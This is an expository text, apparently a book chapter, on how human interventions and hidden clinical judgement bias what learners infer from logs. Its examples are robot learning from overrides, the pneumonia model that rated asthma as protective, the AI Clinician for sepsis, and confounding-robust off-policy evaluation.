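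A good overseer therefore breaks the condition on visits in the same way as she eliminates overlap. If she never lets the car hold its speed in front of a cyclist, N(s, a) stays at zero for that action and its estimate stays at its starting value. If all estimates start at 0 and braking carries a penalty of 0.1 for lost time, the learner ends up with estimates of 0 for holding speed and −0.1 for braking, so it will hold speed in front of the cyclist once the driver has gone. Starting the estimates at −100 would make the software brake, but because of the designer's guess rather than evidence in the log. The error also spreads to earlier moments of the trip, because the estimate for approaching the van uses the highest estimate in the next situation. That is the untested 0, so the approach looks safer than it is.

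More trips with the same driver do not supply the missing evidence, because she will keep preventing the same action. But a log that marks overrides contains some of it, because each mark records that a person judged the proposed action, or where it was leading, unacceptable.

### Learning from marked interventions

Several robot-learning methods use this evidence. The simplest keeps the person's actions and leaves out the software's. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, had four people teach a simulated drone to land on a small platform. The person flew the drone for the first half of the training episodes, then the software flew it for the second half while the person could take over by holding down a joystick trigger. While the trigger was down, the system added the person's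 actions to the training data.

After 20 episodes, the combination of demonstrations and interventions landed the drone successfully in 90.25 per cent of evaluation runs, against 76.25 per cent for a policy trained on 20 demonstrations, and it used 38 per cent fewer human data points. Goecks and colleagues attribute the gain to the interventions, which showed the policy how to recover from errors. The demonstrations rarely included such recoveries, as in the racing game of Ross and colleagues. Interventions alone did worst, since a policy that starts out random gives the overseer little useful behaviour to improve.

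*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system that also learns from the robot's own actions. A person monitors a robot arm and can take control when it is about to fail. The aim is to improve the robot's own policy, so each step in the log is flagged as a human demonstration, a robot action or an intervention.

The flags matter because every run in the log eventually succeeds. When the robot was about to fail, the person rescued it. Liu and colleagues found that existing offline reinforcement-learning methods had difficulty estimating values from such data. Good and bad robot actions lead to the same final success, so a learner has little basis for telling them apart.

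Sirius imitates the actions in the log but uses the timing of takeovers to weight them. It chooses the policy π that maximizes the average of w(s, a) · log π(a | s), where w(s, a) is the weight on action a in state s. The person's corrections get a high weight, and the robot's actions just before a takeover get a low one, on the assumption that the person stepped in because the robot was going wrong. Plain imitation would copy those earlier actions too. Liu and colleagues report policy success rates 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots than the best earlier methods achieved.

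The weighting assumes that people intervene at the right moment and that their interventions help. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Q-OIL*. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and the researchers compared their interventions with the choices of a separately trained, high-performing policy. People usually took over after the robot had made no progress for a while and rarely in response to a single bad action, so the action that caused the trouble could have come well before the takeover.

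Their corrections were also far from perfect. The expected number of steps to the goal for an intervention action was on average 3.16 times that for the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 per cent of the interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. An override mark is therefore good evidence that somebody was dissatisfied with the robot, but weaker evidence that the replacement action was right.

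The finding about timing also affects the models of oversight described above, in which P_A and the driver's response o in the worked example depend only on the present situation. If people respond to the last several seconds, two moments with identical entries in the log can lead to different overrides. The situation field then needs to include recent history, or the analyst will treat the overseer's response as random when it is not.

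Teegavarapu and colleagues use interventions as hints about where to explore. Their method adds a bonus to the reward at each step under human control, which encourages the robot to try similar actions. But ordinary value estimates pass rewards back to earlier steps, so the robot would also learn to value the mistakes that led the person to take over. With a bonus of 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the robot's action just before the takeover would gain 0.495 in value, and an action ten steps before it would gain about 0.45.

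To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates. One uses only the task reward. The other adds the bonus at the present step but takes its value for the next situation from the first:

target for the second estimate = task reward + bonus + γ · (first estimate at the next step)

The bonus therefore applies only to the human's actions. When the researchers used a single estimate instead, performance fell as they increased the bonus. A learner can make this separation only if the log shows exactly where the human took control.

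### Whether the final tests were unassisted

Marks also let researchers report supervised and standalone performance separately. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), which extends Sirius to robots that handle many tasks, defines "autonomous performance" as the policy's ability to reach its goals without human intervention, and uses another measure for the success of the whole system under monitoring.

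Other papers report how much help the robot needed, which is a less direct measure. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people share control of several robots, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round, so it had more room to improve. Neither figure measures the success rate without human help.

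The share of steps under human control can be especially misleading when other software also assists. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. People controlled the arm for only 0.77 per cent of the training steps, but two automatic helpers could also take over. One steered the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the other ran a programmed plan. Including these helpers, the policy was assisted for 56 per cent of the steps. On two of the tasks, policies trained without the helpers or human correction never succeeded.

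Lin and colleagues judge what the policy can do by its performance without assistance. During training, their system regularly sets aside a stretch in which the helpers may not act, and checks whether the arm makes enough progress along the demonstrated path. Several passes in a row lengthen the next stretch, and a large deviation or a safety interruption shortens it. The log therefore records what happens when the policy acts without help, which the log of a constantly assisted run would not. A person can still stop the arm, so the most dangerous outcomes remain missing.

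After training, the policies succeeded in 89.67 per cent of test episodes on average, over 60 episodes per task. Lin and colleagues describe the policy's success on one task as "independently evaluated", but they never state outright that the final tests ran without the helpers or a person. Goecks and colleagues are somewhat clearer. They saved the drone policies during training and scored each one afterwards over 100 landings, a procedure with no role for the human trainer.

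Teegavarapu and colleagues likewise tested their policies in separate episodes and counted interventions only during training, which suggests that nobody intervened in the tests, although they do not say so in the main text. On a task in which two arms put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, their method succeeded in 50 per cent of 30 test episodes, while the best competing method never completed the task. If those tests were unassisted, they are direct evidence of how the policy performs alone, which no supervised log can provide. But 30 episodes are too few to learn much about rare harm. Even if all 30 had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in ten at 95 per cent confidence.

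## The pneumonia model that counted asthma as protective

Doctors can't withhold care from sick patients to see how many die, so hospital records mostly show how patients fared with treatment. In the mid-1990s, a University of Pittsburgh project used such records to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care cost far less. One of its programs learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, and the project's members thought asthmatic patients died less often because they got faster and more intensive care.

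The doctors' extra care would have affected the records in the same way as a hidden override, by improving the outcome without leaving any trace the learner could use. It wasn't an actual override, because no program was making admission decisions at the time.

### Records from admitted patients only

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11 per cent died. Each record held 46 facts, including the patient's age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma, but none described the treatment.

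The hospitals had admitted all of these patients, so the data contained no examples of home treatment, the action the project aimed to recommend. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have given better data, but they considered such a trial unethical because it would probably have sent some severely ill people home.

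The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their main measure was the share of patients predicted to survive who had died. Among the roughly 30 per cent of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent had died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other whether the group predicted to survive was 10 or 60 per cent of patients, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one model.

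One of the eight was a program that learned readable rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues made this program more cautious by counting a death in the low-risk group as many times worse than a needless "high risk" label. At a ratio of 30 to 1, it rated 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of them (1 per cent) had died, which was about the level of safety the project's doctors wanted. But all 1,521 had received hospital care, so the 1 per cent is a death rate under that care. As Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledge, it applies to home treatment only if such patients would die no more often at home.

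### How the researchers noticed the pattern

Both papers list asthma as an input, but neither reports a rule about it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana had worked on the original project.

The most accurate model was a neural network. In the 1997 comparison, it had about 600 numerical weights, and nobody could read a rule off them. The researchers assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it for asthma but could not tell what else needed correcting, so they decided not to use it on patients. They went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each fact about the patient. The logistic regression model had also given asthma a negative weight,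 but they could easily change that weight to zero or a positive number.

The network was never used to decide anyone's care, so there are no records of it harming patients. The danger is inferred from what doctors know about asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients, so the pattern itself doesn't rest on anyone's memory. The model has the form

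log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one fact, and each fᵢⱼ gives the joint contribution of two. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, and a doctor could look at each one on a graph. On these records, choosing a readable model did not reduce accuracy. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died in 85.8 per cent of cases, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression and 84.6 per cent for random forests, a less readable method.

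Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues plot the effect but don't give a number for it. Their graph's scale ends at −0.4, and a score that low would reduce an average patient's predicted risk from 10.9 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, so the effect is probably no larger than that.

### A correct forecast and a dangerous rule

A model trained on such records estimates the risk of death averaged over the care that similar patients received:

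P(death | patient) = Σ_c P(care c | patient) · P(death | patient, care c)

The recorded death rate for asthmatic patients averages over the care they received, just as the log of proposals in the worked example averaged over the safety driver's reactions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of asthmatic patients get intensive care and 5 per cent of those die, while the rest get ordinary care and 20 per cent of those die. The recorded death rate is then 6.5 per cent, well below the average for all patients. If 30 per cent would die if sent home, a hospital that used the recorded rate to decide whom to send home would underestimate the danger more than fourfold.

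The 6.5 per cent forecast is still correct for patients who get the usual care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that has to set prices and put money aside for future care. The insurer doesn't change how doctors treat anyone, so including the asthma pattern improves its estimates. But a hospital that uses the same forecast to decide admissions changes the care that made the forecast correct.

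Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care. If the researchers changed the model so that asthma raised the predicted risk, it would probably score slightly worse on that test, even though it would be a safer guide to admissions.

The records show a low death rate among asthmatic patients, but the reason for it is the doctors' interpretation. Caruana and colleagues state that these patients usually went directly to intensive care, but they give no figures on treatment. Caruana's 2017 account is more guarded. He recalls the project's doctors saying that the pattern was probably real, and that hospitals probably admitted most such patients at once, possibly to intensive care. He adds that people with asthma may pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

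The danger of treating asthmatic patients at home depends on why they died less often. Doctors who fear asthma may admit asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia whom they would otherwise have sent home. The asthmatic patients in the records would then be less ill than the others and would die less often even with ordinary care, and some might have done well at home. But if intensive care kept them alive, sending them home could be fatal. The 46 facts recorded about each patient cannot show which explanation is right because they omit treatment.

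### Correcting only the patterns someone notices

In the readable model, a doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions as a whole. But the new value has to come from medical judgement, because the records do not show how asthmatic patients fare without the extra care. Deleting the term does not fully remove asthma from the model, because another input counts how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, the patient has.

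Researchers could instead remove asthma from the data and retrain the model, but Caruana warns that dropping such variables does not solve the problem. The model may still learn part of the pattern from related variables, such as wheezing.

Caruana and colleagues use pregnancy to explain why they did not simply correct the neural network for asthma. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment and so die less often than other patients, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended treating these women at home. Correcting the network for asthma would not have fixed that error, which nobody would have known to look for.

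The pregnancy example is hypothetical, but the newer model revealed similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and in 2017 Caruana reported the same for heart disease. He and his colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. The rule-learning program of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so a team that corrected only the problems it found in the rules would have left these patterns in the network.

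Even when a model is fully readable, someone has to notice that a pattern looks wrong. The asthma term stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed. If good care only halves the extra risk from a condition, the model will still show the condition raising risk, as doctors expect, and they will have little reason to question it.

Inspection also becomes harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They could not present all of it, so they examined the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients. They also looked closely at age and found that the model predicted a lower risk for newborns. They attribute this partly to hospitals not releasing newborns who seem to be at risk. This is another human decision that affects the outcome but does not appear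 as a treatment in the data.

### The same problem in other clinical models

In *Opening the "Black Box"*, a 2024 interview with the *North Carolina Medical Journal*, Caruana says that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's intended use. He gives no count to support this, so it's best read as the opinion of someone who has inspected many such models. He also gives an example of missing overlap. If a hospital always gives a daily aspirin to patients with certain heart conditions, it has no record of how they fare without it.

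Treatment can also distort the risk curve for a single blood test. *Hidden Risk from Round Numbers in Clinical Decisions* summarizes a 2025 analysis by Lengerich, Caruana, Nunnally and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which used readable models to find sudden jumps in risk and curves that run in the wrong direction. For example, the recorded risk falls at high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, possibly because doctors start treatment at those levels. A program that assumed the lower recorded risk meant less need for care would rate some of the sickest patients as safer than patients with milder kidney trouble, and might recommend less treatment. The summary suggests that doctors could use such curves to find patients just below a cut-off who need help sooner.

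A hospital can catch some of these errors by monitoring a model after installing it. If the hospital sent asthmatic patients home because the model rated them low-risk, and more of them died, the deaths would contradict the forecast, but only after the harm was done. Monitoring can miss the opposite error. If a model wrongly predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, and doctors stop treating them, their deaths make the forecast look correct. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still predict well after deployment.

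### Adding patients treated at home

The Pittsburgh researchers later obtained records that included patients treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients from five medical institutions and trained 11 models to predict "dire outcomes", which included death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock.

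Under this definition, a patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care still counts as a bad outcome. This is similar to scoring every override as a harm in the worked example, and it means the danger of a condition is less likely to be hidden by good care. The definition had a substantial effect, since 27 of the 79 dire outcomes among the test patients were intensive-care admissions without death or a severe complication. But the definition does not cover patients whom doctors sent to intensive care as a precaution or treated early on an ordinary ward.

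A neural network again did best, ranking a patient with a dire outcome above one without in 86.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 77.4 per cent for logistic regression. The gap may overstate the network's advantage, because logistic regression had reached 82.8 per cent with fewer training cases.

Of the 686 test patients, the network would have sent 394 home. Five of them, or 1.3 per cent, had a dire outcome, compared with 5 of the 280 patients whom doctors treated at home, or 1.8 per cent. Cooper and colleagues assume that the 132 of the network's 394 patients who had been in hospital would have fared the same at home. Under that assumption, the network appears to send more people home at no extra risk. The other figures in the paper imply that 3 of the 5 dire outcomes occurred among these 132. If hospital care had prevented three more, sending all 394 home would have led to 8 dire outcomes,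 or 2 per cent, which is higher than the doctors' rate.

The paper estimates that the network could save about 1.5 billion dollars a year in the United States, a figure that depends on the same assumption. In support, Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions of death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The trial is good evidence for a model that doctors consult, but weaker evidence for one that decides by itself.

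In 1997, Cooper and colleagues planned to use these records to predict outcomes separately for home and hospital treatment. Such a model would include the choice of where to treat the patient, which the first data set lacked. But hidden confounders, such as how a patient looked or whether a relative could help, may have influenced the doctors' choices and made home treatment look safer than it would be for the patients they kept in hospital.

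## Sepsis treatment policies learned from intensive-care records

Unlike the first pneumonia data set, which left out treatment, intensive-care records include the drugs and doses each patient received, so a program can use them to compare treatments. But the records omit much of what the staff saw at the bedside and why they acted, so a program trained on them can mistake the effect of the staff's judgement for the effect of a dose.

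In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein to restore blood pressure. If the pressure stays too low, the patient is in septic shock, and doctors add *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, over 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

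### How the AI Clinician chose doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used offline reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They developed their program, the AI Clinician, on 17,083 stays in five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. They trained 500 candidate models on 80 per cent of these stays and used the rest to choose one. They then tested the chosen model on 79,073 stays in 128 other American units.

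The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour windows, at most 18 per patient. For each window they took 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and sorted the patients into 750 groups with similar values. These groups are the situations in the log. The action has two parts, the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the window. Each part has five levels, from none to the top quarter of doses, which gives 25 possible actions.

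The program counted how often each action in each situation led to each next situation. The reward at the end of a record was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with a discount γ of 0.99 per window. The program then used *policy iteration*, which calculates the value of each situation under the current policy, switches to the best action in each, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep to treatments that doctors chose fairly often.

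The data were sparser than the number of patients suggests. The 750 situations and 25 actions form 18,750 pairs, and the 13,666 training stays contain at most 246,000 windows, an average of about 13 per pair.

On the test data, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician at 84.5, on a scale from −100 to 100. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients whose actual doses came closest to its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

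The program learned from doctors' decisions about two drug doses every four hours, and most of the about 100,000 patients in the data were used only to test it. *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (Wighton), the university's announcement, said the system had learned from all of these patients and every decision their doctors made.

### How much the estimate depended on a few patients

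The researchers could not let the program treat patients, so they reweighted the test records to resemble its choices. They assumed that it would follow its own recommendation 99 per cent of the time and split the other 1 per cent among the 24 remaining actions. If doctors were equally likely to give the recommended dose or a particular alternative, giving the alternative once cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. Nearly all the weight goes to patients whose doctors happened to agree with the program in one time window after another.

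The published figures suggest that very few patients determined the result. After discounting, a survivor's 100 points are worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3 in a record of 18 windows and about 87.75 in a record of 14. When the researchers redrew the test sample 2,000 times, the middle half of their estimates for the AI Clinician ran from 84.3 to 87.7. When they repeated the analysis with slow laboratory results delayed by four hours, the range was 85.1 to 86.0, which are the scores of survivors with 17 and 16 windows. Matches this close would be expected if one or a few survivors carried almost all the weight in many of the samples. Komorowski and colleagues don't report this, so it is an inference from their numbers.

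The doctors' reported score of 56.9 roughly fits the death rate in the test data. There, 16.4 per cent of patients died in hospital, and (0.836 − 0.164) × 84.3 is 56.6. By the same arithmetic, a score of 84.5 would mean that almost no patients died, which is hard to believe when the only change is better doses of two drugs.

The finding about matching doses is also weaker than it looks. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83 per cent of the time, and the program would have given none 70 per cent of the time, so they must have agreed on "none" at least 53 per cent of the time. Their vasopressor doses matched 58 per cent of the time, so at most 5 percentage points of that agreement involved patients on the drug. Patients who never need a vasopressor are usually less ill, so one would expect fewer of them to die whether or not the program's doses were good.

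Gottesman and colleagues had warned about such evaluations in *Evaluating reinforcement learning algorithms in observational health settings* (2018). *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) cites that paper on the statistical errors of off-policy evaluation, and on doctors who act on things the record omits, such as a patient's appearance or social circumstances. It also cites the paper in support of giving rewards throughout a stay, which makes evaluation more reliable. The AI Clinician's reward came only at the end of the stay.

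Three of the researchers who developed the AI Clinician wrote the 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare with Gottesman. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) cites these guidelines for the point that a lack of overlap makes evaluation fundamentally difficult even without hidden confounders.

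In February 2019, Jeter and colleagues posted a critique that examined the doses the program suggested for individual patients and questioned whether its policy was optimal. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They gave further details of their method, partly because the work brought together two very different research communities, intensive care and machine learning.

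### What a four-hour total leaves out

Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops sharply. A nurse raises the vasopressor to a high dose for ten minutes, the pressure recovers, and she turns the dose down again. The AI Clinician's data would show the high dose for the whole four-hour window, just as for a patient who needed it throughout. The researchers also averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate within each window, which can hide a brief crisis. The entry also doesn't show whether the pressure fell before or after the nurse raised the dose.

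Komorowski and colleagues document how they summarized doses and measurements. Readers can only infer how much clinicians adjusted treatment within each four-hour window, but any such adjustment was an override that the summaries hid. If a pump gave the recommended dose for four hours and nobody adjusted it, the patient might receive a treatment that does not appear in the records.

The grid also leaves out other treatments. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that sepsis care includes controlling the source of infection and managing failing organs, but say that including every treatment would have required a much larger data set. About half of the patients were on a ventilator at some point. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of sepsis decisions, counts diuretics among the main treatments because doctors may later need to remove fluid they gave earlier. If the staff removed excess fluid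 and the patient survived, the survival would count in favor of the large volume given earlier.

Namkoong and colleagues point out that clinicians rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, which hospitals rarely code in electronic records. Other illnesses that complicate sepsis often go unrecorded too. If doctors give more vasopressor to patients because they look grey and clammy, and such patients die more often, the higher dose will look harmful in the records. If doctors give a treatment mainly to patients who look likely to recover, it will seem to work better than it does.

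Komorowski and colleagues did account for one human decision of this kind, the withdrawal of treatment. When doctors judge that further care is futile, they may stop the vasopressor and let the patient die. A learner could mistake this for an attempt to save the patient's life. The researchers therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. They could do so because these decisions left a recognizable trace in the records, which is usually not true of a doctor's impression of a patient's skin or breathing.

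### Bounding the effect of hidden judgement

An analyst can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. Namkoong and colleagues extend an older method for single decisions to a sequence of them. They limit how much the hidden factor can change the odds of a treatment, where the odds are the probability of giving it divided by the probability of withholding it. For a choice between treating and not treating, the model is

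log odds of treatment = κ(H) + b(U) · log Γ

H is the patient's recorded history, U is the hidden factor, and κ(H) is the part of the decision that the record explains. The function b(U) lies between 0 and 1, so for two patients with the same recorded history, the odds of treatment can differ by at most a factor Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, the hidden factor does not affect treatment. If Γ is 2 and one patient has a 50 per cent chance of treatment, another with the same history can have at most a 67 per cent chance.

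In an invented example, 1,000 patients have identical records. Doctors give half of them an antibiotic on arrival, and 80 per cent of those survive, compared with 70 per cent of the others. The antibiotic seems to save ten in every hundred patients who receive it.

To estimate survival if everyone were treated, the analyst has to know how the 500 untreated patients would have fared with the antibiotic. Under the model, their odds of survival with it would be at least 1/Γ times those of the treated patients. The treated patients' odds are 4 to 1 (80 per cent survival), so with Γ = 2 the untreated patients' odds would be at least 2 to 1 (67 per cent). Survival if everyone were treated would therefore be at least the average of 80 and 67 per cent, or about 73 per cent.

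The same reasoning gives an upper limit on survival if nobody were treated. Without the antibiotic, the treated patients' odds of survival would be at most twice the untreated patients' odds of 7 to 3. That is 14 to 3, a survival rate of 82 per cent. Overall survival could then be as high as 76 per cent, which is above 73 per cent, so the antibiotic might have no effect or even do harm.

The two limits meet at Γ = 12/7, or about 1.7, where hidden judgement could account for the whole difference. Suppose the antibiotic has no effect, and 750 of the patients will survive with or without it. If the doctors can partly tell who will live, and treat 53 per cent of those who will live and 40 per cent of those who will die, the records will show 80 per cent survival among treated patients and 70 per cent among untreated patients.

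Namkoong and colleagues suggest choosing Γ by asking the doctors who made the decisions. The right value can be large when a person is watching for danger. In the worked example, seeing the cyclist raised the safety driver's odds of slowing down from 1:1 to 39:1, so Γ was 39.

### The simulated sepsis experiment

Namkoong and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated patients, for whom they could calculate the true effect of any policy. The simulator describes each patient by four vital signs and diabetes status. The available treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and a run lasts at most five steps. Discharge scores +1 and death −1.

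A simulation study compared a policy that always gives antibiotics at the first step with one that withholds them at that step. Both policies act optimally afterwards, and the one that gives antibiotics is actually better. In the simulated log, a hidden factor that improved the patient's prospects also made staff more likely to give antibiotics at the first step. In one version, with a true Γ of 5, this factor raised the chance of antibiotics from 31 to 69 per cent. Standard off-policy evaluation exaggerates the benefit of antibiotics when such a factor is present.

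The researchers then calculated bounds for a range of assumed values of Γ. The bounds confirmed the advantage of antibiotics until Γ reached 5.6, where the lower bound for the better policy met the upper bound for the worse one. The true value was 5, so an analyst who assumed that value would have reached the right conclusion. A cruder bound, which divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by it, stopped confirming the advantage at Γ = 1.75. An analysis may therefore fail to confirm a policy's benefit because its bounds are too loose.

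The experiment allowed hidden judgement to affect only the first decision. An emergency doctor had told the researchers that unrecorded factors often influence the first choice of antibiotics. The researchers assumed that staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements. This assumption is less plausible for the AI Clinician's doses, because nurses and doctors keep watching the patient.

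### Why confounding at every step is worse

Namkoong and colleagues use a simple model to show how a small influence on each decision accumulates. In the model, treatment has no effect, and half of the patients have a hidden sign that they will survive. With Γ = 2, staff treat 59 per cent of the patients with the sign at each step and 41 per cent of those without it.

The treatment has no effect, yet after one decision 59 per cent of the treated patients survive, compared with 41 per cent of the untreated. A patient with the sign is 1.41 times as likely to be treated at each step, and these ratios multiply. Among patients treated at all five of five steps, those with the sign outnumber the others by 5.7 to 1, so 85 per cent survive. Over 18 steps, the AI Clinician's maximum, the ratio is 512 to 1, and survival is 99.8 per cent among patients who were always treated and 0.2 per cent among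 those who were never treated.

Reweighting the log cannot correct this, because the weights use only the recorded history. A valid bound must allow for distortions of this size, so after a few steps it may include almost every possible result. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable when hidden factors can affect every decision. Their tighter method does not extend even to a handful of confounded decisions, because the calculation then becomes a harder kind of optimization problem.

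### Delphic offline learning

Pace and colleagues try to learn a reasonable policy without fixing Γ in advance. Several different environments can produce the same log, as in the pair that Kausik and colleagues constructed, so Pace and colleagues train a set of models that each fit the log but assume a different hidden factor. They use each model to estimate the value of an action under the new policy. They call the variance between these estimates *delphic uncertainty*, after the ambiguous answers of the oracle at Delphi.

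Since more data would not reduce this uncertainty, the learner subtracts a penalty from its target for each action:

new target = ordinary target − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the delphic uncertainty of action a in situation s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The learner avoids actions whose value depends heavily on which hidden explanation is true. The method can still miss an error if all the trained models share it, because they are only a sample of the possible worlds. Pace and colleagues used 10 models for simulated sepsis and 15 for real records.

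The simulated data omitted whether a patient had diabetes. The method correctly assigned the highest uncertainty to vasopressors, which called for caution because they were the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes. Its policies also did better than those of standard offline learning, particularly when the confounding was strong.

The real records came from more than 33,000 intensive-care stays in Bern, and the policy decided each hour whether to give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. The researchers hid up to 14 recorded facts, such as age and diagnosis, from the learner but used them to evaluate the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, hiding all 14 lowered a standard method's score from 68.2 to 59.3 and the delphic method's from 67.6 to 62.2, so the delphic penalty prevented part of the loss. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that facts the hospital never recorded were missing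 from both the training and the evaluation.

Six clinicians in Switzerland and Britain also judged 45 cases. Each case showed 12 measurements and two treatments, one chosen by a policy that imitated the hospital's staff and the other by either the delphic or the standard method. The clinicians did not know which was which. They generally preferred the delphic choices to imitation when much of the patient's information was hidden from the learner, but preferred imitation when little was hidden.

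This is modest evidence for the method. The researchers created synthetic patients by sampling each measurement separately, and chose cases on which the policies disagreed. The clinicians ranked the outcomes they expected, so the exercise shows which treatments looked sensible to them on limited information, but not which patients would have lived.

### Improving on standard care

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, offer a method of safe policy improvement for a single treatment decision that allows for hidden confounders. They limit how far a patient's true odds of treatment can differ from the odds calculated from the recorded facts, again to a factor of Γ. For each treatment, they then calculate the worst and best average outcomes consistent with the data.

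With outcomes scored so that lower is better, their upper bound on how much worse the new policy could be than the baseline is

R⁺ = average over patients of Σₐ [ Q⁺(a, x) · π(a | x) − Q⁻(a, x) · π₀(a | x) ]

Q⁺ is the worst average outcome of treatment a for patients with recorded facts x, and Q⁻ is the best. π is the new policy and π₀ is the baseline. If R⁺ is negative by more than a margin for sampling error, the new policy is better with high probability, provided the true confounding stays within Γ. The test is strict because it compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, so even a policy identical to the baseline would fail it.

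The margin is large for realistic data. With outcomes between −1 and 1, Γ = 2, a 5 per cent chance of error and 10,000 patients, it is about 0.95, before adding a further allowance for the policy's flexibility. With a million patients it is about 0.1. The estimate may be useful with far fewer patients than the formal guarantee requires.

Hess and colleagues give the standard of care as an example of the baseline policy, but in their formula the baseline π₀ depends only on the recorded facts x. A written protocol may fit that description, but the decisions of doctors who also act on unrecorded observations do not. If those observations help the doctors, a new policy can be better than the protocol and still worse than the doctors. The records already contain the average outcome of the doctors' decisions, so a hospital that wants to replace those decisions with a new policy should compare the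 policy's worst case with that average.

The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and on a stroke trial. The trial had assigned treatments at random, so they created confounding by removing some patients according to their blood pressure and deleting the blood-pressure column. Their method produced the best treatment policy of those compared. On the synthetic data, it was clearly better than standard methods when confounding was strong, but somewhat worse when Γ was only 2, because it guarded against a larger error than was present.

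### Treatments that staff never let run their course

None of these methods can recover the outcome of an action that staff always prevented. If nurses stop an infusion after ten minutes because the patient reacts badly, the records contain only the outcome of a ten-minute infusion. Namkoong et al. and Hess et al. both assume overlap, so their bounds do not apply to such cases.

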